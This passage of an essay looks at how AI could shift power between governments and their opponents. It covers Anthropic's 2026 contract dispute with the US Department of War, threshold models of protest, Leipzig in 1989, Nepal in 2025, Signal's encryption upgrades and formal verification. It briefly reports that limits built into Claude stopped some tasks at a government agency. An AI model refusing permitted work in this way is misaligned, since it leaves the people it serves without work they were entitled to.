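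AI might also refuse orders. Anthropic trains Claude using a document it calls a constitution, in which it asks the model to see itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have needed. Claude is supposed to refuse to help with one even if Anthropic asks. But the constitution is written for the company's general models and doesn't cover all its specialised ones. And while General Xu's superiors could imprison him but not change his conscience, a government that has its own copy of a model can retrain it, as companies have done to remove Chinese censorship from DeepSeek's.

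A ruler's opponents will have AI as well. Courts, newspapers and opposition parties can use it to find evidence of a plot, and rival security services can use it to watch each other. This works best when the systems are about equally good. Even then, a government with a hundred times as many chips as its opponents can run a hundred times as many copies of the same model. Access to AI also does not give an opposition party the physical force to stop an armed drone.

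### Companies as a check and as a dominant group

If governments come to depend on AI more than on officials and soldiers, the firms that supply it will gain some of the power to refuse to cooperate. For now, the firms' employees have this power too. In 2018 about 4,000 Google workers signed a petition against Project Maven, in which the company helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract expire. In 2025 Google dropped its public promise not to build AI for weapons. An AI company that automates its own research will have fewer employees who can object.

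Companies can also become dominant groups. Britain's East India Company conquered much of India, and in the early nineteenth century it had about 200,000 soldiers, around twice as many as the British army. It ruled until 1858, when the British government took over after a large rebellion that began among the company's Indian troops.

An executive can affect a war by withholding a service, even though no AI company has an army. In September 2022 Elon Musk declined a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink satellite coverage to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Musk said that agreeing would have made his company, SpaceX, complicit in a major act of war, but whether or not he was right, neither Ukrainian nor American voters had chosen him to make that decision.

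### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 a contract dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tested how far an AI company can limit a military's use of its product. Two federal rulings addressed the case. Neither side disputes most of the history given in one of them, the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

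American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

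Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law had not anticipated AI. For example, US agencies can buy records of people's movements from data brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine these records into a profile of almost anyone. Allowing "all lawful uses" could therefore permit some of the mass surveillance that was impractical with earlier technology.

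On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. He was thus threatening to label the company a danger to national security while also implying that it was essential. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the military and some other agencies up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth banned military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company.

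OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. It said the agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but Amodei told his staff that the agreement's safeguards were "safety theater". Hegseth had already reminded Anthropic that the department had plenty of other suppliers. Like General Xu, Anthropic could refuse to take part but couldn't stop others from replacing it.

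#### Each side's case

The government's main argument is democratic. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and said they belonged to the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives". An army also has to know that its equipment will work. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had suggested that the department phone for permission if it needed an exception to one of the two restrictions. An Anthropic executive had also questioned how Claude was used in a military operation, though Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection.

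Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the government's position, makes a similar point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but thinks the military faces too much uncertainty if a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

Anthropic replied that the department could have bought something else. Its lawyer told the appeals court that the law required Hegseth to look for a less drastic measure before using a label normally reserved for companies from hostile countries, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The company also denied that it could sabotage anything, saying that once it has delivered a model to the department's systems, it cannot see the prompts, change the model or switch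 it off.

#### Two courts, two answers

Because Hegseth had used two different laws, Anthropic had to bring its challenges in separate courts. It won in California on 27 August but lost in Washington on 25 September, when the D.C. Circuit ruled against it by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Whose sabotage the law covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
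| Is Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No. It cannot reach a model once the department has it | Yes. Limits built into Claude had stopped some government tasks |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes. It made an example of a critic | No. It objected to the refusal of a contract term |
| Was the procedure fair? | No. Anthropic had no chance to respond beforehand | Yes. It got prompt notice and could respond afterwards |

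The Washington judges were right that a supplier can build its preferences into a model and that these may matter on a battlefield. But the best-documented refusals are a weak example of this danger. They happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which used Claude's ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The military version had fewer restrictions, and the department could test each model before using it.

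The government also behaved as if it did not expect sabotage. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, the National Security Agency began using Anthropic's Mythos model, according to news reports cited in the California ruling. A government that feared sabotage by a supplier would be unlikely to give it sensitive work, though it could want a company's product and still worry about the company's conditions.

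The Washington court had a stronger argument on free speech. Anthropic had called for limits on military AI for years, and the department had kept buying from it. The department acted only after negotiations failed, according to extracts in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, did not decide the free speech question because she concluded that the law did not authorise the exclusion. Frazier criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling instead of considering the threats Congress had in mind, in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026).

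The latest ruling, from Washington, may not be final. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The court had not responded by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to do so. The full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

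If Anthropic eventually wins, companies will be able to refuse the military's terms with less fear that the government will try to ruin them, but they still won't be able to prevent the uses they object to. Even the California court agreed that the department can choose its supplier, so the department can buy from any company that accepts its terms or run an open model without anyone's permission.

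## How opposition grows and how surveillance stops it

Soldiers or drones that obey every order help a ruler once a crowd has gathered, but he would usually prefer that no crowd gather. Most people look at how many others are protesting before they decide whether to join, so a ruler who stops the first few protesters can sometimes keep the rest from joining.

### One hundred people in a square

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Granovetter (1978), turns this idea into a simple model. Each person has a *threshold*, the number of others who must already be taking part before she joins. At that number, the benefits to her start to outweigh the drawbacks. Joining gets safer as the crowd grows, because the police are less likely to catch any one person.

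Suppose 100 people are standing in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must be protesting before that person joins. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts to protest, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are protesting. Now change one person's threshold from 1 to 2. The first person still protests, but nobody is willing to be second, so the protest ends with one participant. Granovetter points out that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, though the two crowds are almost identical.

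More generally, if a share *r* of the crowd has joined so far, the share at the next step is *F(r)*, the proportion of people whose threshold is *r* or lower. The protest stops growing when

*F(r) = r*

Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. With a standard deviation of 12.2, about six people out of 100 end up taking part, but with a slightly larger one, nearly everyone does. A ruler who knew only the average level of anger in his country could not tell which outcome to expect.

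Arresting one person can have the same effect as changing one person's threshold. If the police detain the person with threshold 1 in the original crowd, only one person protests. If they detain the person with threshold 40, 40 people protest. Detaining one of the 100 at random leaves about 50 protesters on average, but police who know who would go first can prevent the whole protest by detaining that person. Good surveillance can therefore save a ruler from arresting thousands of people.

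Real crowds are sturdier than this one. If two people held each threshold from 0 to 99, arresting any one of the 200 would make no difference to the rest. People also act on impulse, and Macy and Evtushenko, in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, found that a little randomness makes cascades less fragile, since someone may join before their threshold is reached and fill a gap. An arrest may also change the thresholds of those who remain, by frightening or angering them.

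Whether people protest depends on what they expect others to do, as well as on their grievances. *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (Lohmann 1997) gives an example of ten people, any three of whom can overturn the regime. Each would gain 1 from a change of regime and would personally lose somewhere between 0 and 1 by protesting. A person joins if the chance that her participation will be decisive exceeds that loss. If everyone expects the others to stay at home, nobody joins. But the same ten people could also settle into a pattern where each joins with a probability of 3.6% and the revolt succeeds about 0.5% of the time, or one where each joins with a probability of 28% and it succeeds about 57% of the time. In a crowd of 100,000, one person is hardly ever decisive, and Lohmann accepts that huge turnouts are a challenge for this kind of theory.

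AI that reads a country's messages could give a ruler a better estimate of how many people dislike him. It would have more trouble estimating people's thresholds for joining a protest, because they may not know their own until they see a crowd outside. Kuran recounts that early in 1917, weeks before the Tsar fell, Lenin predicted in a speech in Switzerland that his generation would die before the revolution reached Russia. Kuran suggests that successful revolutionaries often turn on their former supporters because they remember how quickly the last government collapsed. But he may overstate how surprising revolutions are, since Slantchev and Matush (2019) dispute the common claim that nobody foresaw those of 1989.

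### Leipzig, autumn 1989

East Germans had good reason to be afraid of protesting. In June 1953 about 500,000 of them joined a revolt, which the state put down violently with the help of Soviet troops. For the next 36 years there were no mass demonstrations. But in the summer of 1989, tens of thousands of people left for the West through Hungary and other neighbouring countries, which showed those who stayed how many others were unhappy with the regime.

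In Leipzig a small congregation had met at St Nicholas' Church on Mondays since the early 1980s to pray for peace. On 4 September about 1,200 people gathered there with banners calling for an open country, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* The police made arrests the following week, and some activists received prison sentences of several months. In response, people across the country protested in their support.

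The police then accidentally helped start the first big march. Runde Ecke Leipzig's *September 25, 1989* recounts that on 25 September they blocked the roads from the church to the market, so the crowd went another way and met people waiting in side streets. The two groups walked together along the city's ring road, and the surprised police let them.

| Monday in 1989 | Demonstrators | What happened |
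|---|---|---|
| 4 September | About 1,200 | Arrests followed a week later |
| 25 September | About 5,000 | The police did not intervene |
| 2 October | Up to 20,000 | Security forces tried to block the march |
| 9 October | At least 70,000 | Security forces withdrew |
| 16 October | About 120,000 | The country's leader, Erich Honecker, resigned two days later |
| 6 November | More than 300,000 | The Berlin Wall opened three days later |

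In Kuran's theory, each larger crowd made it safer for the next group of people to stop hiding their views. Lohmann puts more weight on what the crowds revealed about the government. If thousands of ordinary people risk prison to complain, their neighbours learn that the government is probably worse than they thought. Lohmann's *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994) covers 42 Monday demonstrations between 1989 and 1991, which died out slowly once people had little left to learn from them.

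In this theory, the effect of a protest depends partly on how many people were expected to come. A march of 20,000 is encouraging if people expected 5,000 and discouraging if they expected 50,000. The presence of moderates is also more informative than that of committed dissidents, because everyone already knows that the dissidents dislike the government. The two explanations are hard to separate because a large crowd both makes protest safer and reveals discontent.

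#### Why the security forces did not fire

On 9 October the authorities meant to end the demonstrations. *The Triumph of Nonviolence in Leipzig* (Schneider, 1990) describes the preparations. Officials warned factory workers to stay out of the centre after 4pm and told mothers to collect their children from nurseries there by 3pm. Hospitals added beds and stocked up on blood. The police had tear gas, dogs and armoured trucks, and officers heard that a peaceful outcome was unlikely. Honecker had already ordered that riots be "prevented from the start", but it is unclear whether anyone gave a specific order to shoot.

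About 8,000 members of the security forces were waiting when 70,000 people set off around the ring road. Activists had handed out 30,000 leaflets asking both sides to avoid violence. Six well-known local people, including the conductor Kurt Masur and three Communist Party officials, had also appealed for calm in a statement read out in churches and broadcast that evening. According to Runde Ecke Leipzig's *October 9, 1989*, the police chief recommended a retreat. The acting head of the local party could not reach Honecker by phone, so he called off the operation himself at about 6.30pm.

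Schneider thinks the size of the crowd mattered more than the appeal. But the crowds in Beijing that spring were larger, and the army fired on them in June. China's leaders had given a clear order and replaced the general who refused it, whereas Leipzig's officials would have had to take responsibility for a massacre on their own. Soviet troops, who had helped save the East German regime in 1953, stayed in their barracks. The Leipzig demonstrators were also peaceful, which made it harder for nervous officers to justify shooting.

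One provincial official's hesitation while his boss was not answering the phone may have prevented many deaths. A system of armed drones might have acted on Honecker's standing order without further approval.

Protests spread across the country after 9 October. By early November, party leaders in a dozen provinces had resigned (Los Angeles Times, 1989).

#### Could the Stasi have arrested the right people?

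The Stasi knew who many of the dissidents were through its vast network of informers, but by October 1989 this was not much use. Dale's *Of 'Raisins' and 'Yeast'* notes that leaders of New Forum and other opposition groups met in Leipzig on 24 September and arranged to meet again on 22 October, by which time Honecker had gone. In one survey of about 200 East Germans, 45% had joined a demonstration but only 5.5% belonged to an opposition group. Most demonstrators came with friends, relatives or colleagues. Everyone knew the time and place, so nobody had to organise the marches, and a Stasi general complained that the peace prayers "don't need to be organized any longer".

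Dale thinks some researchers have wrongly concluded from this that organisers were unimportant. Activists and a few stubborn pastors had spent years turning St Nicholas' into a place for political criticism, despite death threats and pressure from church leaders. If the Stasi had stopped them in the mid-1980s, people might have had nowhere obvious to gather in 1989. Surveillance is therefore probably most useful to a ruler long before a crowd appears, when he has the least reason to see a few people praying in a church as dangerous.

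### When a bigger crowd keeps people at home

In the threshold model, people who expect a larger protest are more likely to join. *Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) tested this in Hong Kong, where opponents of Chinese Communist Party rule used to march every 1 July. A week before the 2016 march, the researchers asked students at one university whether they planned to go and how many of the others they expected to go. The true share planning to go was 17%. The day before the march, the researchers told a random two-thirds of the students this figure. Two weeks later, they asked all the students whether they had gone.

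| | Students who had guessed too low | Students who had guessed too high |
|---|---|---|
| Change in expected turnout of other students | Up 4.5 percentage points | Down 9.5 points |
| Change in their own turnout | Down 2.1 points | Up 6.4 points |

Students who learned that more people would protest than they had expected became less likely to go, and those who learned that fewer would became more likely to go. Only 37 of the 1,234 students went, so the result depends on the choices of a few dozen people. The smaller effect on turnout is also only weakly significant. But the two groups moved in opposite directions, each against the threshold model's prediction, so chance is a less likely explanation.

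Cantoni and colleagues suggest that some students thought the march would be big enough without them. Others may have expected the government to tolerate a small march but crack down on a large one. Turning up to a small march also does more to impress politically committed friends.

These reasons apply best to a regular march in a partly free city. In East Germany any protest was dangerous, so a larger crowd mostly made it safer. The researchers expect the usual pattern in a one-off uprising that will either topple a dictator or fail. Protest in Hong Kong has since become more dangerous, more like it was in East Germany. Beijing imposed a national security law in 2020, and the annual march stopped.

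Protesting can also become a habit. *Persistent Political Engagement* (Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which randomly chosen Hong Kong students received an indirect incentive to attend one march. A year later they were more likely to attend another, though their political views had not changed. The effect was strongest where many of their classmates had received the same incentive, so friendships probably helped to sustain it. A government that prevents one march may therefore also reduce turnout at later ones.

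### When repression brings people out

Arresting early joiners works only if it doesn't persuade other people to take their place. In May 2013, Turkish police burned the tents of a few dozen people who were trying to save the trees in an Istanbul park. Within weeks, the interior ministry estimated that some 2.5 million people had joined protests around the country. The political scientists Erdem Aytaç, Luis Schiumerini and Susan Stokes surveyed participants and found that many had joined because they were angry at the police. The government stayed in power, but the park remained.

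Repression can silence its targets without deterring others. Jennifer Pan and Alexandra Siegel studied prominent Saudis whom the government had imprisoned for what they wrote online. Most of those released became more careful, but their followers did not, and some criticised the royal family more than before. The arrests also led more people to search for the prisoners' names on Google.

The effect of police repression on protest seems to depend on what the police target. Christopher Sullivan studied the archives of Guatemala's National Police from 1975 to 1985, when the state murdered many of its opponents. When the police targeted the hidden work of opposition groups, such as holding meetings, training members and raising money, protest later declined. When they attacked open demonstrations, protest tended to escalate. This may be because fewer people see a raid on a private meeting than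 see the police beat a crowd. However, the police may have chosen their targets partly by how strong the opposition already was, which could explain some of the difference. Guatemala's violence was also extreme even for a dictatorship, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

AI surveillance is best suited to the kind of repression that worked in Guatemala. It can help the police find a meeting and quietly punish the people who attended, without producing a martyr. But the effect may last only as long as the surveillance. Arturas Rozenas and Yuri Zhukov found that the Ukrainian communities that suffered most from Stalin's famine in the 1930s were more loyal to Moscow while it could credibly threaten to punish them, and less loyal once it could not.

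### How often civil resistance succeeds

The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compiled the best-known data on attempts to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. Among 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, 53% of the mainly nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. The nonviolent campaigns were much larger on average. More people can join a strike than a guerrilla army, and a large movement is more likely to include the relatives and friends of soldiers and officials.

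Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign in the data had failed once 3.5% of the population had taken part in its largest event. Activists have treated this as a target, which for the United States would mean about 12 million people. It is better seen as a description of rare events, since fewer than 20 campaigns have reached 3.5% and Chenoweth has since identified two that failed anyway. About 4% of the population joined a revolt in Brunei in 1962, and more than 6% joined the 2011 uprising in Bahrain. Bahrain's Sunni monarchy recruited many of its police from Sunnis abroad, who had few ties to the mostly Shia protesters, and Saudi Arabia sent troops to support the government.

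Most successful campaigns involved well under 3.5% of the population. Large numbers may also be partly a result of success, since many people join only when a government already seems about to fall. The 70,000 people in Leipzig were about 0.4% of East Germany's population. If the security forces had opened fire that evening, the later crowd of 300,000 might never have gathered.

The share of nonviolent campaigns that achieved their aims fell from about 65% in the 1990s to less than 34% from 2010 to 2019. Armed campaigns fared even worse, at about 8%. Chenoweth offers several explanations. Campaigns have become smaller, with average peak participation falling from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010. They rely more on marches, which hurt a government less than strikes do, and more of them have a violent fringe. Social media can bring a crowd together before it has leaders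 who can negotiate or plan the next step, and it makes participants easier to monitor. Governments have also learned from one another how to infiltrate and divide their opponents.

The success rate may also have fallen for reasons unrelated to tactics. Many of the weakest dictatorships fell around 1989, so later movements faced tougher opponents, some of them supported by Russia or China. If social media makes campaigns easier to start, more will start with little chance of winning, which lowers the success rate even if no individual movement's chances fall. The data are not sufficient to determine how much each factor matters. AI surveillance is unlikely to be the main cause, because the decline began before most police forces had it.

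The decline counts against the idea that easy communication would bring down dictators. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, had already criticised the popular story that a state that depends on people hiding their opinions becomes vulnerable once social media lets them find each other. Protesters still need to stay united after the first march, which the threshold model leaves out.

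Some researchers also doubt that nonviolence alone explains why protest movements succeed. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley found that in most transitions to democracy where civilians protested without guns, some protesters also rioted, threw stones or burned buildings.

### Nepal, September 2025

On 4 September 2025 Nepal's government, led by Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli, ordered internet providers to block 26 social media platforms, including Facebook, WhatsApp, YouTube and Signal. It said the companies had failed to register under rules meant to curb fake news and hate speech. Many young Nepalis thought the government wanted to silence them. For weeks they had been sharing pictures of politicians' children with designer clothes and expensive cars, in a country where about one in five young people had no job.

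The ban gave millions of people the same grievance on the same day. They used VPNs to get around it and organised on TikTok, which had registered and so was still available, and on Discord, a blocked chat service popular with gamers. On 8 September tens of thousands marched on parliament in Kathmandu. Some broke through the barriers, the police fired live rounds, and nineteen people died that day.

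The government lifted the ban that night, but by then people were protesting about the deaths. On 9 September crowds defied a curfew and set fire to parliament, the Supreme Court, the main government complex and the homes of leading politicians. Oli resigned that afternoon, five days after the ban, and the army took control of the streets in the evening. By mid-September officials had counted 72 dead: 59 protesters, ten prisoners and three police officers. Thousands of prisoners had escaped.

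In Nepal, 3.5% of the population would be about a million people, far more than appeared on the streets. The shootings were the kind of visible violence that tends to backfire, and the army did not try to save the prime minister. The protesters relied on speed more than secrecy. Any police officer could have joined the main Discord server and read the plans, but nobody had time to identify its most important members. AI could do that within hours. It is unclear whether arresting those members would have prevented the march or enlarged it.

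The server, run by a youth organisation called Hami Nepal, grew to more than 100,000 members. After Oli's fall, members used it to debate who should lead the country, and in an online poll about half of some 7,700 votes went to Sushila Karki, a former chief justice known for fighting corruption. Nobody checked whether the voters were Nepali. Protest representatives then negotiated with the army chief and the president. On 12 September the president swore Karki in as the country's first female prime minister, dissolved the lower house of parliament and called an election.

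Nepalis voted on 5 March 2026. The Rastriya Swatantra Party, founded less than four years earlier, won a clear majority, and its candidate Balendra Shah, a rapper and former mayor of Kathmandu, became prime minister.

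## How movements protect themselves and win allies

Nepal's protesters could plan in public because they needed only a few days to win. Most movements take years, which gives security services time to identify their members. These movements therefore need to hold some conversations in private. They also need outside allies, such as judges, journalists and engineers, who can make repression harder to carry out or hide.

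### What Signal's upgrades protect

Signal relies partly on Curve25519, one of the 256-bit elliptic curves that Valsorda suspects AI has weakened. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure. But if Valsorda is right, two upgrades that Signal made to guard against quantum computers will prove useful much sooner than expected.

The first, in 2023, changed how a conversation starts. The two phones now agree on one secret using the elliptic curve and another using a lattice method, then mix both into the key. An eavesdropper has to break both methods to read the messages. Kret and Schmidt explain in *The PQXDH Key Agreement Protocol* (2023) that this protects messages that someone records now and hopes to decrypt later.

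But Signal also keeps replacing keys during a conversation, and until 2025 the new keys relied on the curve alone. Suppose border police copy the keys from Anna's phone and give it back. Normally they lose access as soon as Anna's and Ben's phones agree on a new secret. If the police can break the curve, they can work out each new secret from the traffic and keep reading the messages.

The October 2025 upgrade adds lattice secrets to these replacements too. According to Connell and Schmidt (2025), in *Signal Protocol and Post-Quantum Ratchets*, the main difficulty was size. A public key on the curve takes 32 bytes, while the lattice method needs 1,184 bytes in one direction and 1,088 in the other. Attaching that much data to every message would be expensive for people who pay for mobile data by the megabyte. If Signal attached it only occasionally, someone who controlled the network could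 spot the larger messages and block them. So Signal cuts the data into small pieces and sends one with each message, encoded so that any large enough set of pieces can rebuild the whole. An attacker can then prevent the exchange only by blocking nearly every message, which users would notice.

Not every conversation got this protection at once. If one person's app was out of date, the other's fell back to the older method, and conversations that had started before the upgrade kept using it. Signal planned to require the new method everywhere once all its apps supported it.

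Neither upgrade protects against impersonation. The security company Quarkslab noted that each user's long-term identity key still relied on an elliptic curve in October 2025. Someone who could break the curve could calculate Ben's private key from his public one and pose as him. Signal users can compare "safety numbers" to check that nobody has swapped their keys, but the impostor would be using Ben's real key, so the numbers would match. The attacker would have to interfere with conversations as they happened, which is harder to do to millions of people than decrypting an archive of their messages. Leaders therefore have more to fear from impersonation than ordinary members do.

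Lattice methods could also turn out to be weak. Schneier (2026) writes in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that the NSA's urgency surprised him because these methods are relatively new. Hurst wants systems that can change methods again without an outage, and Signal designed its upgrade so it could later switch to a successor.

### Phones and people

In March 2025 the US national security adviser, Mike Waltz, added a journalist to a Signal group in which officials were discussing air strikes on Yemen. Signal's encryption worked, but it protects messages only from people outside the group. The journalist could read everything sent to the group, just as an informer can in a protest group's chat.

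Signal is designed to limit what an informer can prove. Either participant in a conversation could forge a transcript of it, so a transcript alone isn't cryptographic proof that the other person wrote the messages. Kret and Schmidt concede that this protection fails if one participant is already working with a third party during the conversation. It also makes little difference in a country where the police will act on a screenshot.

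Police can do without an informer if they have an activist's phone. In December 2024 Amnesty International reported that Serbian authorities had unlocked journalists' and activists' phones with tools made by the Israeli company Cellebrite, and had put spyware on some of them while the owners were at police stations. Cellebrite later stopped supplying some of its Serbian customers.

Governments have their own reasons to want secure phones. Schneier's *Entries Tagged "Signal"* argues that once officials discuss secrets on ordinary phones, the NSA urgently needs to find and fix flaws in Signal and keep backdoors out of the phones. Dissidents who use the same tools would also be safer, so they have an unintended ally inside the state.

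*What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* (Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy, 2026) mainly advises ordinary users to keep their software up to date. Only the industry can replace the encryption itself.

### When the network is down

Phones can pass messages directly to each other by Bluetooth. In a *mesh network* each phone also forwards other people's messages, so a message can cross a crowd in short hops without a mobile mast. Protesters in Hong Kong used the mesh apps FireChat in 2014 and Bridgefy in 2019. When Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021 and cut off communications, people there downloaded Bridgefy more than 600,000 times within hours, according to its makers.

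Downloads don't show that messages arrived. If phones are scattered at random, a message can travel across a large area only if

*D × π × r² > 4.5*

where *D* is the number of phones running the app per square metre and *r* is their range in metres. The left side is the average number of other phones within reach of each one. With a range of 30 metres, the app needs about 1,600 phones per square kilometre. In a city with 10,000 people per square kilometre, 16% of them would have to be running it. In a protest with one person per square metre, about one in 600 would do. People who walk around can carry messages across gaps, but slowly. Mesh apps therefore work best inside a crowd, where people can also talk to each other, and worst for finding out what is happening in the next town.

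Some of these apps have also been dangerously insecure. In 2020 Martin Albrecht and colleagues found that an attacker could read Bridgefy users' messages, track the users and bring down the network with a single malicious message. Bridgefy then adopted Signal's encryption, but in 2022 Albrecht and others broke the app's security again. Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, released the mesh app Bitchat in July 2025, and within days a researcher showed how to impersonate its users. Even so, one of its developers counted nearly 50,000 downloads in Nepal during the protests that September. People who have lost every other connection will use whatever is available, including new apps whose developers may not have had time to get them checked.

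A satellite link reaches much further. In Iran in January 2026, a few smuggled Starlink terminals served many people, but the state jammed terminals and hunted for their owners. The operator can also cut customers off, so an opposition movement that relies on Starlink depends on SpaceX's judgement. In October 2025 SpaceX said it had disabled more than 2,500 terminals near suspected scam centres in Myanmar.

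Whoever controls a satellite internet terminal has power over the people who depend on it. After most of Sudan lost its mobile networks in February 2024, civilians paid to connect through Starlink, often at places controlled by the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group responsible for mass killings.

### Proving that software is safe

Spyware often gets into a phone through mistakes in the code that opens pictures or documents. In 2021, for example, researchers found that the spyware Pegasus had been entering iPhones through code for an old image format. Developers look for such mistakes by *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzing can't show that no mistakes are left.

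*Formal verification* can rule out whole classes of mistakes in a program. Someone writes down a property the program should have and proves mathematically that the program has it, and a small, trusted checker verifies every step. This suits AI well because, as Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction*, it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, since the checker will reject the proof and the model has to try again.

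Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem that used formal verification on 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that many programs share. Claude started with existing fuzz tests, which had tried many inputs, and proved that no input below 64 megabytes could crash the tested program. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs run to about 180 million lines. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including one in libexpat, which many programs use to read XML files.

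The proofs apply only to 239 entry points in the libraries, on a mathematical model of a computer with a RISC-V processor, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Nearly all phones have Arm processors, so a dissident's phone would need new proofs. A program that never crashes can still leak a password. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about formal verification but warns that verified systems can still have bugs and that people mean very different things by "verified".

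Signal already uses formal verification for its 2025 upgrade. According to Connell and Schmidt, Signal's computers repeat the proofs whenever a developer changes the code, and reject the change if a proof fails. Developers keep changing a messaging app, so a proof done only once would soon be useless.

Most other software relies on people to fix flaws one at a time, and they can't keep up. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to search 281 open-source projects and found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities. By 22 May 2026, outside experts had checked 1,900 and confirmed 1,726, but the projects had fixed only 97, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Anthropic had also confirmed flaws that it hadn't yet reported to the developers, for lack of capacity. Soghoian sees the same problem in encryption, which depends on volunteers and underfunded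 laboratories.

### AI as a witness

Movements win allies partly by showing outsiders what has happened, and AI can help them search more footage than volunteers could watch. The research group Forensic Architecture trained software to recognise one American brand of tear gas canister in pictures from protests. The group had too few photographs to train it on, so they added computer-generated ones. They showed their findings at New York's Whitney Museum in 2019. Warren Kanders, who owned the canisters' manufacturer and was a vice-chairman of the museum, resigned from its board that summer after months of protest.

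Automation can also destroy evidence. In 2017 YouTube introduced software to remove extremist videos, and the software deleted thousands of recordings that Syrians had made of attacks on civilians.

Many people worry that AI fakes will let politicians dismiss genuine recordings. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this in experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who falsely called a scandal misinformation gained support when people had read about the scandal, but generally not when they had watched it on video. The experiments ran between 2020 and 2022, when convincing fake videos were much rarer, so video may have become easier to deny since then.

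A group that handles such evidence may not want to send it to an AI company, which could close the group's account or have to hand over the group's files. The group can instead download an *open-weight* model, one whose trained parameters are public, and run it without an internet connection. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes 4 gigabytes and fits on a laptop. One with a trillion parameters takes 500 gigabytes and needs a server that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

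Nobody can withdraw an open model from the dissidents, secret police or terrorists who have a copy. Open models probably help states more than small movements in absolute terms, because states can afford the servers to run them and small movements usually can't. But a ban would not remove the copies states already have, and it would leave law-abiding charities dependent on a few companies.

### Courts and leaks

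A court can stop secret surveillance only if someone can show that it exists. In February 2013 the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to one NSA programme by five to four, because Amnesty International and the other claimants could not prove that it affected them. That June, newspapers began to publish documents that Edward Snowden had leaked, including an order for a Verizon subsidiary to hand over its customers' phone records. The American Civil Liberties Union was a customer, so it could sue over this second programme. In 2015 an appeals court ruled the bulk collection illegal, and Congress ended it.

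Snowden faces criminal charges in the United States and has lived in Russia since 2013. Leaks can also expose legitimate secrets. A congressional committee concluded in 2016 that most of the documents he took had nothing to do with individual privacy. No one has found a reliable way to encourage only the leaks that a court would later vindicate.

Lawsuits against suppliers are slow and expensive. WhatsApp, which belongs to Meta, sued NSO in 2019 for using Pegasus against about 1,400 WhatsApp users, few of whom could have paid six years of legal fees themselves. In 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million. The judge cut this to around $4 million but ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp.

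Court rulings also do little to protect people if governments won't obey them. In February 2024 the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated the right to privacy by demanding that the messaging app Telegram help decrypt end-to-end encrypted chats. But Russia had already left the human rights convention and passed a law against carrying out the court's new judgments.

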